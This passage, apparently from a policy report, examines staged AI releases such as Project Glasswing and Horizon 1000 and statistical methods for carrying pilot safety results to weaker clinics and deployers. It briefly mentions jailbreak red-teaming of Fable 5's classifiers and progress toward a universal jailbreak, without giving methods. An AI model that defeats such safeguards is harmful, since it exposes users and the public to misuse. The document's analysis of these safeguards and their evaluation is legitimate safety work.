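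At each stage, the developer must decide who gets access, what to record, what would justify moving to the next stage, and what it could undo. It can log requests and cut off access if it runs the model on its own computers and users connect over the internet, but not if it lets people download the model.

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is the best-known early staged release, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls it the standard example of using time as a policy tool. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, smallest first, and looked for misuse as it did so. Anyone could download each version, so each stage released a larger model to the same audience. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and admitted testers from a waiting list, which it dropped in late 2021. Developers have since often given selected testers access before a public launch.

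A new release stage can add more users of the same kind or add weaker deployers, and only the second tests whether a safety finding transfers to weaker deployers. Suppose ten large banks use a system 3,000 times without harm. By the rule of three, the true harm rate at such banks is probably below 1 per 1,000. If the release grows to 100 large banks and 30,000 total uses without harm, that limit falls to 1 per 10,000. But a credit union with one IT worker learns almost nothing about its own risk from the extra 27,000 uses, because none took place at a similar institution.

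Even that test is hard to interpret if the developer changes the product at the same time, for example by adding safeguards before it admits the public. If the harm rate then stays level, the safeguards may have offset the effect of weaker users, or there may have been no such effect.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

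Glasswing's purpose was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted partners to repair the most widely used software first. Choosing strong organisations made sense because when a company like Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including clinics outside the project. Anthropic did not set out to test how weaker organisations would cope with the model, so it would be unfair to call the project a failure for not doing so.

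In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A water company may well run older equipment than Apple does, so this stage added variety. But the entry conditions kept out organisations with poor security, and the focus on critical software left out nearly all small ones.

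| Stage in 2026 | Who got access | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 partners | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| Early June | About 150 more | Same model, after meeting security requirements |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with safeguards on dangerous topics |
| August | Business customers of a code-scanning product | Findings and suggested fixes from Mythos 5, without direct access to it |
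| October | Verified security staff, including some individuals | Three tiers with different security requirements |
| November | The public, and vetted organisations | Fable 5.2 for the public, Mythos 5.2 for the vetted |

Weak deployers first gained access in large numbers with the public release of Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with classifiers added. These are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic justified the release by citing the strength of these classifiers. In a bug bounty, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

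That is evidence about attackers, and it has little bearing on whether a well-meaning office with no expert would notice a wrong answer. The Glasswing partners' experience doesn't settle that question either, because they had expert teams and a version without the same safeguards.

The release also turned out to be reversible. That summer the US government issued an export control directive, and Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later restored Fable 5, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, a set of US organisations regained Mythos 5 after government approval. Suspending access stops further use but can't undo what users have already learned. It also hurts those who depend on the model. A large bank can switch to another supplier, but a small clinic may have nobody who knows how.

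### Who qualifies now

Access has spread well beyond the original partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is open to paying subscribers, and security workers can apply for looser safeguards and for Mythos 5.2 through a verification scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has a basic tier for defensive work, which accepts individuals, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, and aims to answer applications within two days. Organisations in this tier must attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and that at least every seven days they replace the keys their software uses to connect. Stricter rules start on 15 December 2026.

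The higher tiers, for staff who test defences by attacking them, also require background checks and organisation-controlled devices. The US government helps review every application for the top tier. An earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program page lists reasons for refusal, including doubts about an organisation's identity and the legal environment it works in.

These rules are reasonable protection against theft and misuse, but they also build in site selection bias. If no approved user ever leaks the model, that may be because the rules excluded the organisations most likely to leak it. For example, a rural hospital where nurses share one login could not truthfully claim to meet even the basic requirements, and its account would be the easiest for an attacker to steal.

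Axios reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI runs a scheme similar to Anthropic's.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and sent its findings to the maintainers. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

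So the project did reach organisations with little capacity, but they received its reports and mostly did not use the model. This is the project's best evidence about weaker deployers. The figures below come from the company's public dashboard, as *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted it in May and as Anthropic (2026) last updated it.

| Flaws of all severities in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
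|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

In May it was too early to judge, because maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. By November, those 90 days had passed for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

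The true position is probably somewhat better. Maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and no outside firm checked 3,225 of the reports before they went out, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. Still, these corrections would have to be very large to change the overall conclusion.

The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Withholding them was defensible because publishing a flaw before people have updated their software helps attackers. The dashboard now gives details of flaws whose waiting period is over. His complaint about patching has held up better. Delays at Anthropic also cause problems. VulnCheck, a security firm, found 18 flaws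 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

A patch also does nothing until somebody installs it. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing details of the flaw. A bank that installs updates within a week is safe by then, but a town council that installs them every three months may still be running the flawed version when the instructions for attacking it are public.

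### When a head start helps

Commey's model makes this condition exact. A head start is useful only if a defender has protection in place before attackers get a comparable model and before the public release. If μ is one divided by the defender's average time to deploy protection, λ is one divided by the attackers' average time to get a comparable model, and τ is the length of the head start, and if both times are random with a constant chance per day, then:

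chance that the head start helps = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average. With a six-month head start, a defender who takes two weeks on average has a 96% chance of being protected in time. That chance falls to 52% for a defender who takes six months and 32% for one who takes a year. The attackers' time is an assumption, so the comparison between defenders is more informative than any single figure.

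Two weeks is also the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. But most of the serious flaws the company had reported were still unpatched at that point. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest projects.

Restricting access may put weak defenders at a disadvantage. A criminal group might steal a model, copy its abilities or buy access through an intermediary, while a small charity waits. If attackers get substitutes before ordinary defenders do, restriction gives attackers more time to use the capability while those defenders lack it. Commey says this doesn't justify releasing everything at once, because open release would also help opportunists who could never have got a substitute. Whether restriction is worthwhile depends partly on how fast the weakest defenders can act, which can't be determined from the partners'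 results or the number of flaws found.

### Horizon 1000

OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are planning an AI release for ordinary clinics, and OpenAI calls the whole programme a pilot. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) commits $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aims to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. The tools are meant to help health workers follow complex guidelines and spend less time on paperwork.

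The funding comes to $50,000 per clinic, including the value of the technology. OpenAI has not broken that down into software, training, equipment and continuing help, so it is hard to say how much support a clinic will get. The split matters for safety because $50,000 of free model use would not pay for a coach or someone to phone patients.

The programme starts in Rwanda, and Bill Gates has said that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow. Rwanda is a sensible first choice. Cullinan (2026), in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, reports that the country has extended internet access to about 97% of its population, has more than 60,000 community health workers and has spent over 15 years digitising its health system. But at the same event in Davos, Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, warned that many African primary care facilities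 have no internet and some have no power. Good results in Rwanda would be weak evidence of how well the programme would work in those facilities.

Little news has appeared since the launch. When Gates visited Rwanda in July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) listed Horizon 1000 among his foundation's projects. No safety results or count of participating clinics seem to be public. OpenAI promised to learn "openly" and to judge success by whether care improves, but its announcement describes no method for measuring harm. The partners may have an unpublished plan. If they rely on staff reports, they will probably miss most harms, and the AI Consult studies showed how much safety findings can depend on what evaluators count.

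Gates argues that Africa should get AI early, because waiting until richer countries have benefited would widen the gap in health (*Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, allAfrica, 2026). His argument deserves serious consideration because delay also leads to deaths where there are few doctors, and safety results from rich countries would be a poor guide anyway. Sands described mobile clinics in Chad that use AI to screen Sudanese refugees for tuberculosis because no radiologists are available. The AI's readings are imperfect, but without them the patients' X-rays would go unread.

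An early rollout could produce evidence from weaker clinics themselves, if someone collects it. The Gates Foundation has since committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said gains from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). If those cuts leave a clinic without nurses or drugs, better advice from AI may not help its patients.

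### The case for safeguards run by the developer

Low-capacity deployers may not need much capacity of their own, because the developer can supply it. A safeguard inside the model works the same way in a village clinic as in a teaching hospital, and nobody at the clinic has to install or understand it. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful cyberattack requests that one outside tester sent, some of which used 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

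Developers can also limit what users can do. Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert poses much less risk than one who can give the model instructions. The company's developer console also blocks security workers in the verification scheme from using the looser safeguards until their settings meet the requirements, so nobody has to remember to check.

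An even bigger advantage of central monitoring is the number of patients it covers. Penda's trial would have needed over 100,000 patients to study rare severe events. A thousand clinics with 30 patients a day each would see that many in four days. A developer monitoring all of them could spot a dangerous pattern, such as a wrong dose for one drug, long before any single clinic saw it twice, and could then correct the fault everywhere overnight.

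Better models could also reduce harm at weaker sites. In the invented example from the start, the weaker site had sixteen times the pilot's harm rate. A developer could bring that rate down to the pilot's level, without changing anything on site, by cutting hazardous outputs there from 8% of uses to 0.5%. That is a large reduction, but it is conceivable given how fast models have been improving.

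### Harm that the developer cannot see

Central monitoring shows the developer what users type and what the model replies, but not whether the patient recovered, whether the pharmacy had the drug or whether the nurse read the advice. Somebody still has to find the patients to learn about outcomes, however many consultations the developer can see.

Misuse classifiers are similarly limited because they are designed to detect dangerous requests, and a question about a feverish baby isn't one. If the reply leaves out an urgent test, the exchange still looks reasonable in the log. A second model could check replies for medical errors and would probably catch many, but it would have the same incomplete notes as the first.

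Anthropic keeps logs of traffic on its strongest models for 30 days for safety monitoring, then deletes them in almost all cases. Some large customers are exempt from this storage. Deletion protects privacy, but if a patient comes back three months later with a cancer that the AI missed, only the clinic's own records could show what the tool advised.

Safeguards also flag harmless requests by mistake, and deployers with few resources have fewer ways to work around these errors. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers cautious, and at launch most biology questions went to an older model. A hospital with a research office can apply for an exemption, while a small laboratory may just get worse answers. Anthropic has since reduced the number of false alarms on biology.

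A downloaded model gets none of this central help. The developer can't monitor it, correct it or switch it off, and Commey assumes that skilled users can remove its built-in safeguards. Yet a clinic with an unreliable internet connection has good reason to prefer a model that runs on its own computer. The places with the worst infrastructure may therefore get the least help from the developer.

Remote control also means that one change can affect every site at once. An update can introduce a fault in 1,000 clinics overnight as easily as it can fix one, and a suspension like the one in summer 2026 would leave them all without the tool on the same day.

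### When anyone can deploy a system

Relins and Birks (2026) use policing to make a more basic objection in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Older AI tools, such as facial recognition, each did one job. Building one meant defining the task, collecting labelled examples and measuring the errors, which also produced much of the evidence about safety. The work was slow and needed specialists, so there were few enough systems for regulators and auditors to keep up.

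General-purpose models remove that barrier. The same model can draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort reports about children at risk, and each new use requires only a new prompt. Safety testing used to be part of building a tool, but now a police force can skip it and still have something that appears to work. Officers may also start using these models on their own initiative, without any pilot.

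Relins and Birks add that findings transfer badly between uses because open-ended text has no agreed standard of correctness. They want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until the evidence is adequate, and to prefer simpler tools where those would do. They also want a national body with the authority to decide when a use is safe enough.

Relins and Birks are right that the need for expertise used to act as a brake, but it restrained those who built the tools, not those who bought them. Many organisations that bought older tools had no more expertise than those using chatbots today, and many US hospitals did not report testing their predictive models locally. The claim that nobody can measure accuracy also goes too far. AI Consult runs on a general-purpose model, yet investigators could count the patients whose treatment failed because Penda had given the model one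 job. A police force could likewise have experts compare 500 AI summaries with the original statements, but Relins and Birks worry that nothing now makes it do so.

### What the law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to oversee and monitor them, follow the developer's instructions, and report any serious incident they identify to the developer and the authorities. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, so relying on a developer that keeps logs for only 30 days would not be enough.

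These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including some in policing and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, European deployers that carry out these checks mostly do so by choice or because another law requires it.

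The delay gives small deployers time to prepare, but the Act requires them to assign a competent overseer without funding the position. Everyday uses such as drafting letters usually fall outside the high-risk category. The Act generally does not cover clinics in Rwanda or Kenya treating local patients, so how well patients in Horizon 1000 are protected will depend on national rules and on what OpenAI and the Gates Foundation choose to require.

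## Predicting and testing safety at a new site

A deployer can use a pilot's results to calculate how safe a tool will be at its own site, or it can test the tool there. Calculating is much cheaper, but it needs a pilot that included people and sites like the deployer's own.

### Carrying a result over

A moderator is a characteristic of a site or user that changes the size or direction of an effect, such as how experienced the staff are. If the pilot recorded the moderator, an evaluator can work out the pilot's result at each level of it, then average those results using the new site's mix:

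expected result at the new site = sum of (pilot's result at each level × new site's share of uses at that level)

| Invented figures | Harms per 1,000 uses | Share of uses in pilot | Share of uses at new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| New staff | 6 | 20% | 70% |

The pilot's average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 harms per 1,000 uses. The expected rate at the new site is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.5. The rate more than doubles because new staff handle 70% of the work instead of 20%, although neither group does worse than in the pilot.

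Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, makes this kind of adjustment to a trial of cash grants for young adults in northern Uganda. Within the trial, the grants led to 337 extra hours of vocational training. After Huang reweighted the participants to match the region's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, the estimate fell to 207 hours. It also became much less precise, with its standard error rising from 16 hours to 68. The estimated gain in earnings roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant.

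The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that no unmeasured difference between the pilot and the new site changes the effect. In the example, experienced staff at the new site must catch errors as well as experienced staff in the pilot, which may not be true if queues there are longer. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data, and that it can fail even when they have measured many characteristics. The second assumption is that every kind of user or site at the new location was also present in the pilot.

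A harm rate is harder to carry over to a new site than a comparison between care with and without the AI. Ross, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population*, explain that adjusting a rate for differences between populations has to cover everything that affects the outcome, while adjusting a comparison only has to cover characteristics that change the effect. For example, if sicker patients do worse by the same amount with and without the AI, a larger share of them raises the harm rate but leaves the difference unchanged.

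### Adjusting for the pilot's extra support

The usual methods also assume that taking part in a trial affects people only through the treatment, as *Generalizing conditional average treatment effects from nested randomized trials* (2026) notes. This assumption often fails in AI pilots because coaching and supervision make staff better at catching errors.

Ross and colleagues faced a similar problem with a trial of two drugs for opioid addiction. Both drugs are hard to start because patients first have to stop taking opioids. The trial paid participants for their time and gave them more contact with staff. Of the patients assigned to each drug, 72% started one and 94% started the other, compared with 47% and 73% in another trial. The researchers therefore multiplied the trial's starting rate by a factor, δ, to reflect how much lower it would be in ordinary care, and recalculated the outcome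 for a range of values of δ.

The same arithmetic works for interception:

harm rate = rate of hazardous outputs × (1 − pilot's interception rate × δ) × probability that an unintercepted one causes harm

The table uses the pilot figures from the opening example, in which 5% of outputs are hazardous, 90% of those are caught, and a tenth of the uncaught ones cause harm.

| Interception compared with the pilot | Share of hazardous outputs caught | Harms per 1,000 uses |
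|---|---|---|
| The same (δ = 1) | 90% | 0.5 |
| A fifth lower (δ = 0.8) | 72% | 1.4 |
| Half (δ = 0.5) | 45% | 2.75 |

When staff catch almost all errors, few get through, so if staff then catch a fifth fewer, the harm rate nearly triples.

If every site in the pilot had the same support, the evaluator cannot estimate δ from the pilot's data and has to choose a range from other evidence. The method also assumes that support prevents harm only through the step in question. A research assistant who phones a patient and sends her to hospital prevents harm directly, and the evaluator has to adjust for that separately.

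### When the pilot had no weak sites

Suppose every pilot clinic had a supervisor who reviewed the AI's errors, but many of the later clinics have none. The pilot then has no results for clinics without a supervisor, and more data from the pilot clinics cannot fill that gap in the carry-over formula. According to *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026), researchers in this position need further assumptions or a narrower target. They could narrow the target by applying the finding only to clinics with a supervisor, but safety at the other clinics would remain unknown.

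Huang shows that the size of the error depends on two things:

error from leaving out a group = group's share of the target × difference between its effect and everyone else's

If 10% of later clinics lack a supervisor, even a large difference in the effect at those clinics has a limited influence on the average. If the target is a single clinic without a supervisor, the share is 100%, and the pilot provides almost no information about the size of the effect there. Huang also explains that a pilot at very similar sites can look misleadingly robust because it left out the sites where its results would have varied.

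Evaluators can still set bounds on the average rate of harm. Suppose 40% of a ministry's clinics have supervisors and an expected rate of 2 harms per 1,000 uses, while the rate at the other 60% is unknown. Without any assumption about the unknown rate, the average could be anywhere from 0.8 to about 601 per 1,000. If the ministry assumes the unknown rate is between one and ten times the known one, the range narrows to between 2 and 12.8 per 1,000.

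A sensitivity analysis calculates how high the harm rate in the missing clinics would have to be to change the decision. If the ministry would accept an average of 5 harms per 1,000, the clinics without supervisors could have up to 7 per 1,000, which is 3.5 times the known rate. People who know those clinics can then judge whether a ratio above 3.5 is likely. In the opening example, the weaker site's rate was 16 times the pilot's.

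### Microcredit in Bosnia and Morocco

Even a pilot with some weak sites may not separate the effects of each part of capacity. Suppose some of its clinics have both a supervisor and good records, while the rest have neither and have 12 more harms per 1,000 uses. Because the two are always missing together, the pilot can't show how much each one matters. If their effects simply add up, and neither can exceed 10, a clinic that lacks only the supervisor would have between 2 and 10 more harms per 1,000 uses than a clinic with both.

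Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, generalised this reasoning and tested it on seven trials of microcredit, or small loans to poor households. They set aside one country's result and predicted it from the other six. They described each lending programme with nine terms, built from its interest rate, loan size and method of promotion, but six sites provide only five independent comparisons. More borrowers at the same sites would make each result more precise but would not add a comparison.

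The measured effects in Bosnia and Morocco were almost identical, at about 80 units of household revenue. Under the same assumptions, the method predicted an effect between 37 and 127 for Bosnia but between −1,653 and 4,763 for Morocco, where lending conditions were less like those in the other countries.

The narrow range for Bosnia depends mainly on a strong assumption, that no combination of characteristics matters more than any single characteristic does. Using a milder version of this assumption, or removing any one of the six trials, left it unclear whether the loans helped or harmed. After allowing for sampling error, the range was −1,070 to 1,407. The method may be most useful in practice for showing deployers when the existing evidence can't answer their question.

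### Predicting only the direction

Predicting whether a tool will help or harm at a new site is easier than predicting the size of the effect. To predict the direction, an evaluator chooses pilot sites varied enough that the effect at the new site probably falls within the range of effects at the pilot sites. If the tool reduces harm at every pilot site, it should then reduce harm at the new site too. This reasoning fails if the new site has less capacity than all the pilot sites, as low-capacity sites often do.

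Evidence can be useful even if the tool's benefit isn't statistically significant at every site. To test whether the tool helped at r or more of K sites, the evaluator sorts the one-sided p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one in position r by K − r + 1. With p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20 at four sites, the adjusted p-value for three sites is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, which is reasonable evidence that the tool helped at three or more. But if the remaining site has the least capacity, it is also the most like the sites that will adopt the tool next.

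### A prediction interval from the Kenyan trial

The confidence interval around a trial's average result describes uncertainty about the average. Predicting the result at a new clinic requires a prediction interval, which also allows for real differences between clinics.

In the randomised trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues ran an analysis that let the effect vary between the 16 clinics. The pooled odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.76 (95% interval 0.50 to 1.12), and the clinics' own effects had a standard deviation of 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. An approximate prediction interval takes five steps:

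1. Take the logarithm of the pooled estimate: ln 0.76 = −0.274.
2. Recover its standard error from the interval: (ln 1.12 − ln 0.50) ÷ 3.92 = 0.206.
3. Combine this with the spread between clinics: √(0.206² + 0.22²) = 0.301.
4. Calculate the range: −0.274 ± 1.96 × 0.301, or −0.865 to 0.316.
5. Convert back to odds ratios: 0.42 to 1.37.

If 2% of treatments at a clinic fail without the tool, this range means that between 0.9% and 2.7% would fail with it. The best estimate is that the tool reduces treatment failure, but the calculation also implies about an 18% chance that it increases failure at a new clinic.

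These figures are approximate because the calculation assumes the uncertainty follows a bell curve and treats the spread of 0.22 as exact. The trial's data are compatible with a spread anywhere from 0.01 to 0.67, so 16 clinics are too few to say with confidence how much the effect varies. At a spread of 0.67, the same steps give a range of 0.19 to 3.0.

The interval also applies only to clinics like those in the trial. All 16 share managers and a record system, so a public clinic can't treat 1.37 as its worst case.

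### Designs that test later conditions

Where calculation fails, a study can reproduce the conditions that later sites will face. The designs below test different parts of the harm calculation.

| Design | What it tests | Main cost | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include weak sites | Hazardous outputs, interception and resulting harm together | Collecting data where records are poor | Patients there have the least protection from errors |
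| Randomise who runs the programme | Interception, and the care that limits harm | Dozens of sites for each manager | Organisers must not assign a manager they expect to be unsafe |
| Withdraw support in a planned phase | Interception after the coaches leave | Months of extra follow-up | Support has to return if harm rises |
| Run the AI silently | Hazardous outputs | Expert reviewers' time | Reviewers may see a danger that the clinician missed |
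| Set the largest acceptable increase in harm | The net change in harm | Thousands of patients | Somebody has to decide how much extra harm is tolerable |

A pilot that includes weak sites should choose ones that are weak in different ways, such as a clinic with good internet but no supervisor and another with a supervisor but poor internet. Otherwise it will struggle to separate the effects of each weakness. The pilot also needs strong protection for patients. The Penda trial had an independent safety board that reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. Investigators had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours. Such a board makes the pilot somewhat safer than later use will be. Leaving weak sites out of the pilot doesn't protect their patients if those sites end up using the tool anyway, without monitoring.

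Randomising who runs the programme separates the effect of management from the effect of location, as the contract-teacher trial did in Kenya. For an AI tool, the developer's staff could support a randomly chosen half of the sites and the health ministry the other half. This design needs many sites, since the teacher trial had 64 schools under each manager and still produced only a borderline result.

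If support ends everywhere on the same day, a change in harm might come from the season or a model update rather than the loss of support. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing each site's end date at random. Withdrawing support is easiest to justify when the site would lose it anyway, and researchers should decide beforehand what level of harm would bring the coaches back.

In a silent run, the AI processes real inputs and the software stores its advice without showing it to staff. Experts can then check a random sample, including the reassuring answers that nobody would normally question. If they find that 8% of 400 outputs are hazardous, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points. At ten minutes per output, the review takes about 67 hours. Someone should also screen the most urgent alerts each day and call the clinic if a patient is in danger. A silent run can't measure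 how often staff would intercept hazardous advice, and staff may write different notes once they can see the advice.

### How much extra harm to allow

A trial that finds no significant difference in harm may simply have been too small. Setting the largest acceptable increase in advance, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin, gives the trial a clear test. The tool passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin. For a trial with an 80% chance of passing a tool that makes no difference:

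patients needed per group ≈ 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the usual rate of the outcome and d is the margin, both as proportions. Trials that randomise clinicians or clinics need more patients, because patients who share a clinician or clinic tend to have similar results.

The Penda trial had no such margin. Its results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so the tool would have passed with a margin of 5 more per 1,000. Setting that margin now would be unconvincing, because it could be chosen to fit the known result. For deaths and hospital admissions, the results were compatible with up to about 3.4 more per 1,000. Ruling out an increase of 1 per 1,000 would take about 110,000 patients in total, before accounting for patients who share a clinician.

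Setting the margin is a moral choice as well as a statistical one. A 25% increase in the failure rate means 5 more failures per 1,000 where the usual rate is 2%, but 25 more where it is 10%. Copying a relative margin from a strong clinic would allow more extra harm at a weak one. Patients and staff at the later sites should help set the margin, since a vendor has an interest in a wide one.

### Hybrid trials

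A hybrid effectiveness-implementation trial measures both how a programme affects patients and how well sites carry it out. Some focus on patients' outcomes while collecting information about delivery. Others mainly compare ways of supporting staff while tracking patients' outcomes, and some give both questions equal weight.

An AI trial of this kind could randomly assign clinics to usual care, the software alone, or the software with coaching. Comparing the last two groups would show how much safety depends on coaching. The 2025 rollout at Penda could not show this because software repairs and coaching came at the same time. The trial would also measure interception and the net change in harm.

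This design requires a third group of clinics, and a trial with too few clinics may answer neither question. The software-only group is ethically acceptable only if nobody has good reason to think the software is unsafe without coaching. If a silent run has already found many errors that staff are unlikely to catch, the trial should not include that group.

### Readiness scores

Some organisations offer a score in place of a trial. Jhpiego's *The Deployable AI Index*, from a health nonprofit affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, rates a planned deployment on a scale from 0 to 1:

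score = (core readiness × safety × economics) ÷ friction

Core readiness combines ratings for purpose, people, process and technical performance, so one low rating can pull down the result. Economics covers cost and secure funding, and friction covers how hard it is to fit the tool into existing work. The safety term is the lower of two ratings, one for data security and privacy and one for uptime and stable accuracy. If either is too low, the whole score becomes zero.

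The safety term therefore measures whether the system is secure and reliable, not how many patients it harms. A system that never goes down but consistently gives the wrong dose could do well on it. Funding also has a large effect on the overall score. In Jhpiego's worked example, a district hospital planning to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis scores 0.018. If the hospital found permanent funding at a reasonable cost, its score would rise eightfold to about 0.15, with no change in the risk to patients.

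The example also breaks Jhpiego's own rules. Elsewhere in the document, a pilot is blocked because its process rating is 2.2 out of 5 and the minimum is 2.5, yet the hospital in the example goes ahead with a rating of 2. Jhpiego also calls the hospital ready for a pilot with a score of 0.018, although its scale puts readiness for a small pilot at 0.25.

Nobody has shown that the index predicts harm. Jhpiego describes it as awaiting "empirical validation" and proposes to test whether low-scoring systems fail more often, rather than whether they harm more patients. A test against harm would need equally thorough follow-up at every site, because staff at the least ready sites could report less of the harm that occurs, making those sites look safest.

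The list of evidence behind the ratings is more useful than the score. It includes the share of users who have completed training, staff turnover, and the tool's accuracy on at least 100 local cases. Results from small local tests can still be imprecise. In the example, the hospital tested the AI on 200 patients and found that it detected 88% of tuberculosis cases. If 25 of those patients had the disease, the true detection rate could be from about 69% to 97%.

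### A plan for moving a tool to public clinics

Suppose a health ministry wants to move a tool like AI Consult from a strong private network to its 200 public clinics. All figures in this plan are invented.

The ministry first surveys the clinics and leaves out, for now, the 50 that lack digital records or a reliable connection. Of the other 150 clinics, 60 have a senior clinician on site and 90 do not. The ministry rewrites the model's instructions to match public clinics' patients, guidelines and drug supplies.

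The tool then runs silently for four weeks at six clinics of each type, and physicians review 400 outputs per type. They also count the sound warnings that the clinic could have acted on, to estimate how much harm the tool might prevent. Researchers turn the hazardous outputs into written cases, mix them with cases where the advice is good, and ask local staff to respond. This tests, without risk to patients, how often staff catch hazardous advice. The rate of hazardous outputs and the rate of interception are measured on the same set of errors, so multiplying them is valid. Staff may be more alert in a test than in a busy clinic, so they could miss a larger share of errors in practice.

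| | Senior clinician on site | No senior clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous outputs | 6% | 9% |
| Share that staff miss | 40% | 70% |
| Missed per 1,000 consultations | 24 | 63 |
| Harms per 1,000, if 2% to 10% of missed outputs cause harm | 0.5 to 2.4 | 1.3 to 6.3 |

The ministry has decided in advance not to go live where the top of this range exceeds 5, so clinics without a senior clinician have to wait. The ministry then sets up a phone line to a doctor for the riskiest decisions, such as prescriptions for infants, and repeats the test. Staff now miss 45% of the hazardous outputs, which lowers the top of the range to about 4.

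The ministry next randomises clinics within each type, so that 30 of the 60 with a senior clinician and 45 of the 90 without one get the tool. Coaches visit for three months and then leave, but the phone line stays because the ministry can afford to keep it. An independent board reviews serious events from the start. After the coaches leave, researchers phone 300 patients from every clinic, whether or not it has the tool.

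About 5% of treatments usually fail, and the ministry has set a margin of 1.5 percentage points for each type of clinic. The formula gives about 3,300 patients per group. If similarities between patients at the same clinic multiply that number by 2.5, each group needs about 8,300 patients, and the smallest group has 9,000. The researchers have to make 45,000 calls, which would take 15 people about ten weeks at 60 calls a day each.

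Even this trial is too small to rule out the rarest harms. If 4 patients per 1,000 normally die or go to hospital, the trial could at best rule out an increase larger than about 1.7 per 1,000, which is a rise of more than 40%. The ministry therefore keeps phoning a random sample of patients and reviewing deaths after the trial ends.

If the tool passes only at clinics with a senior clinician, the ministry extends it to the other 30 clinics that have one. At clinics without one, the ministry either enrols more patients, since failing to pass doesn't prove that the tool is harmful, or switches the tool off. The 50 clinics that the ministry left out need their own silent run once they have working records and a connection.
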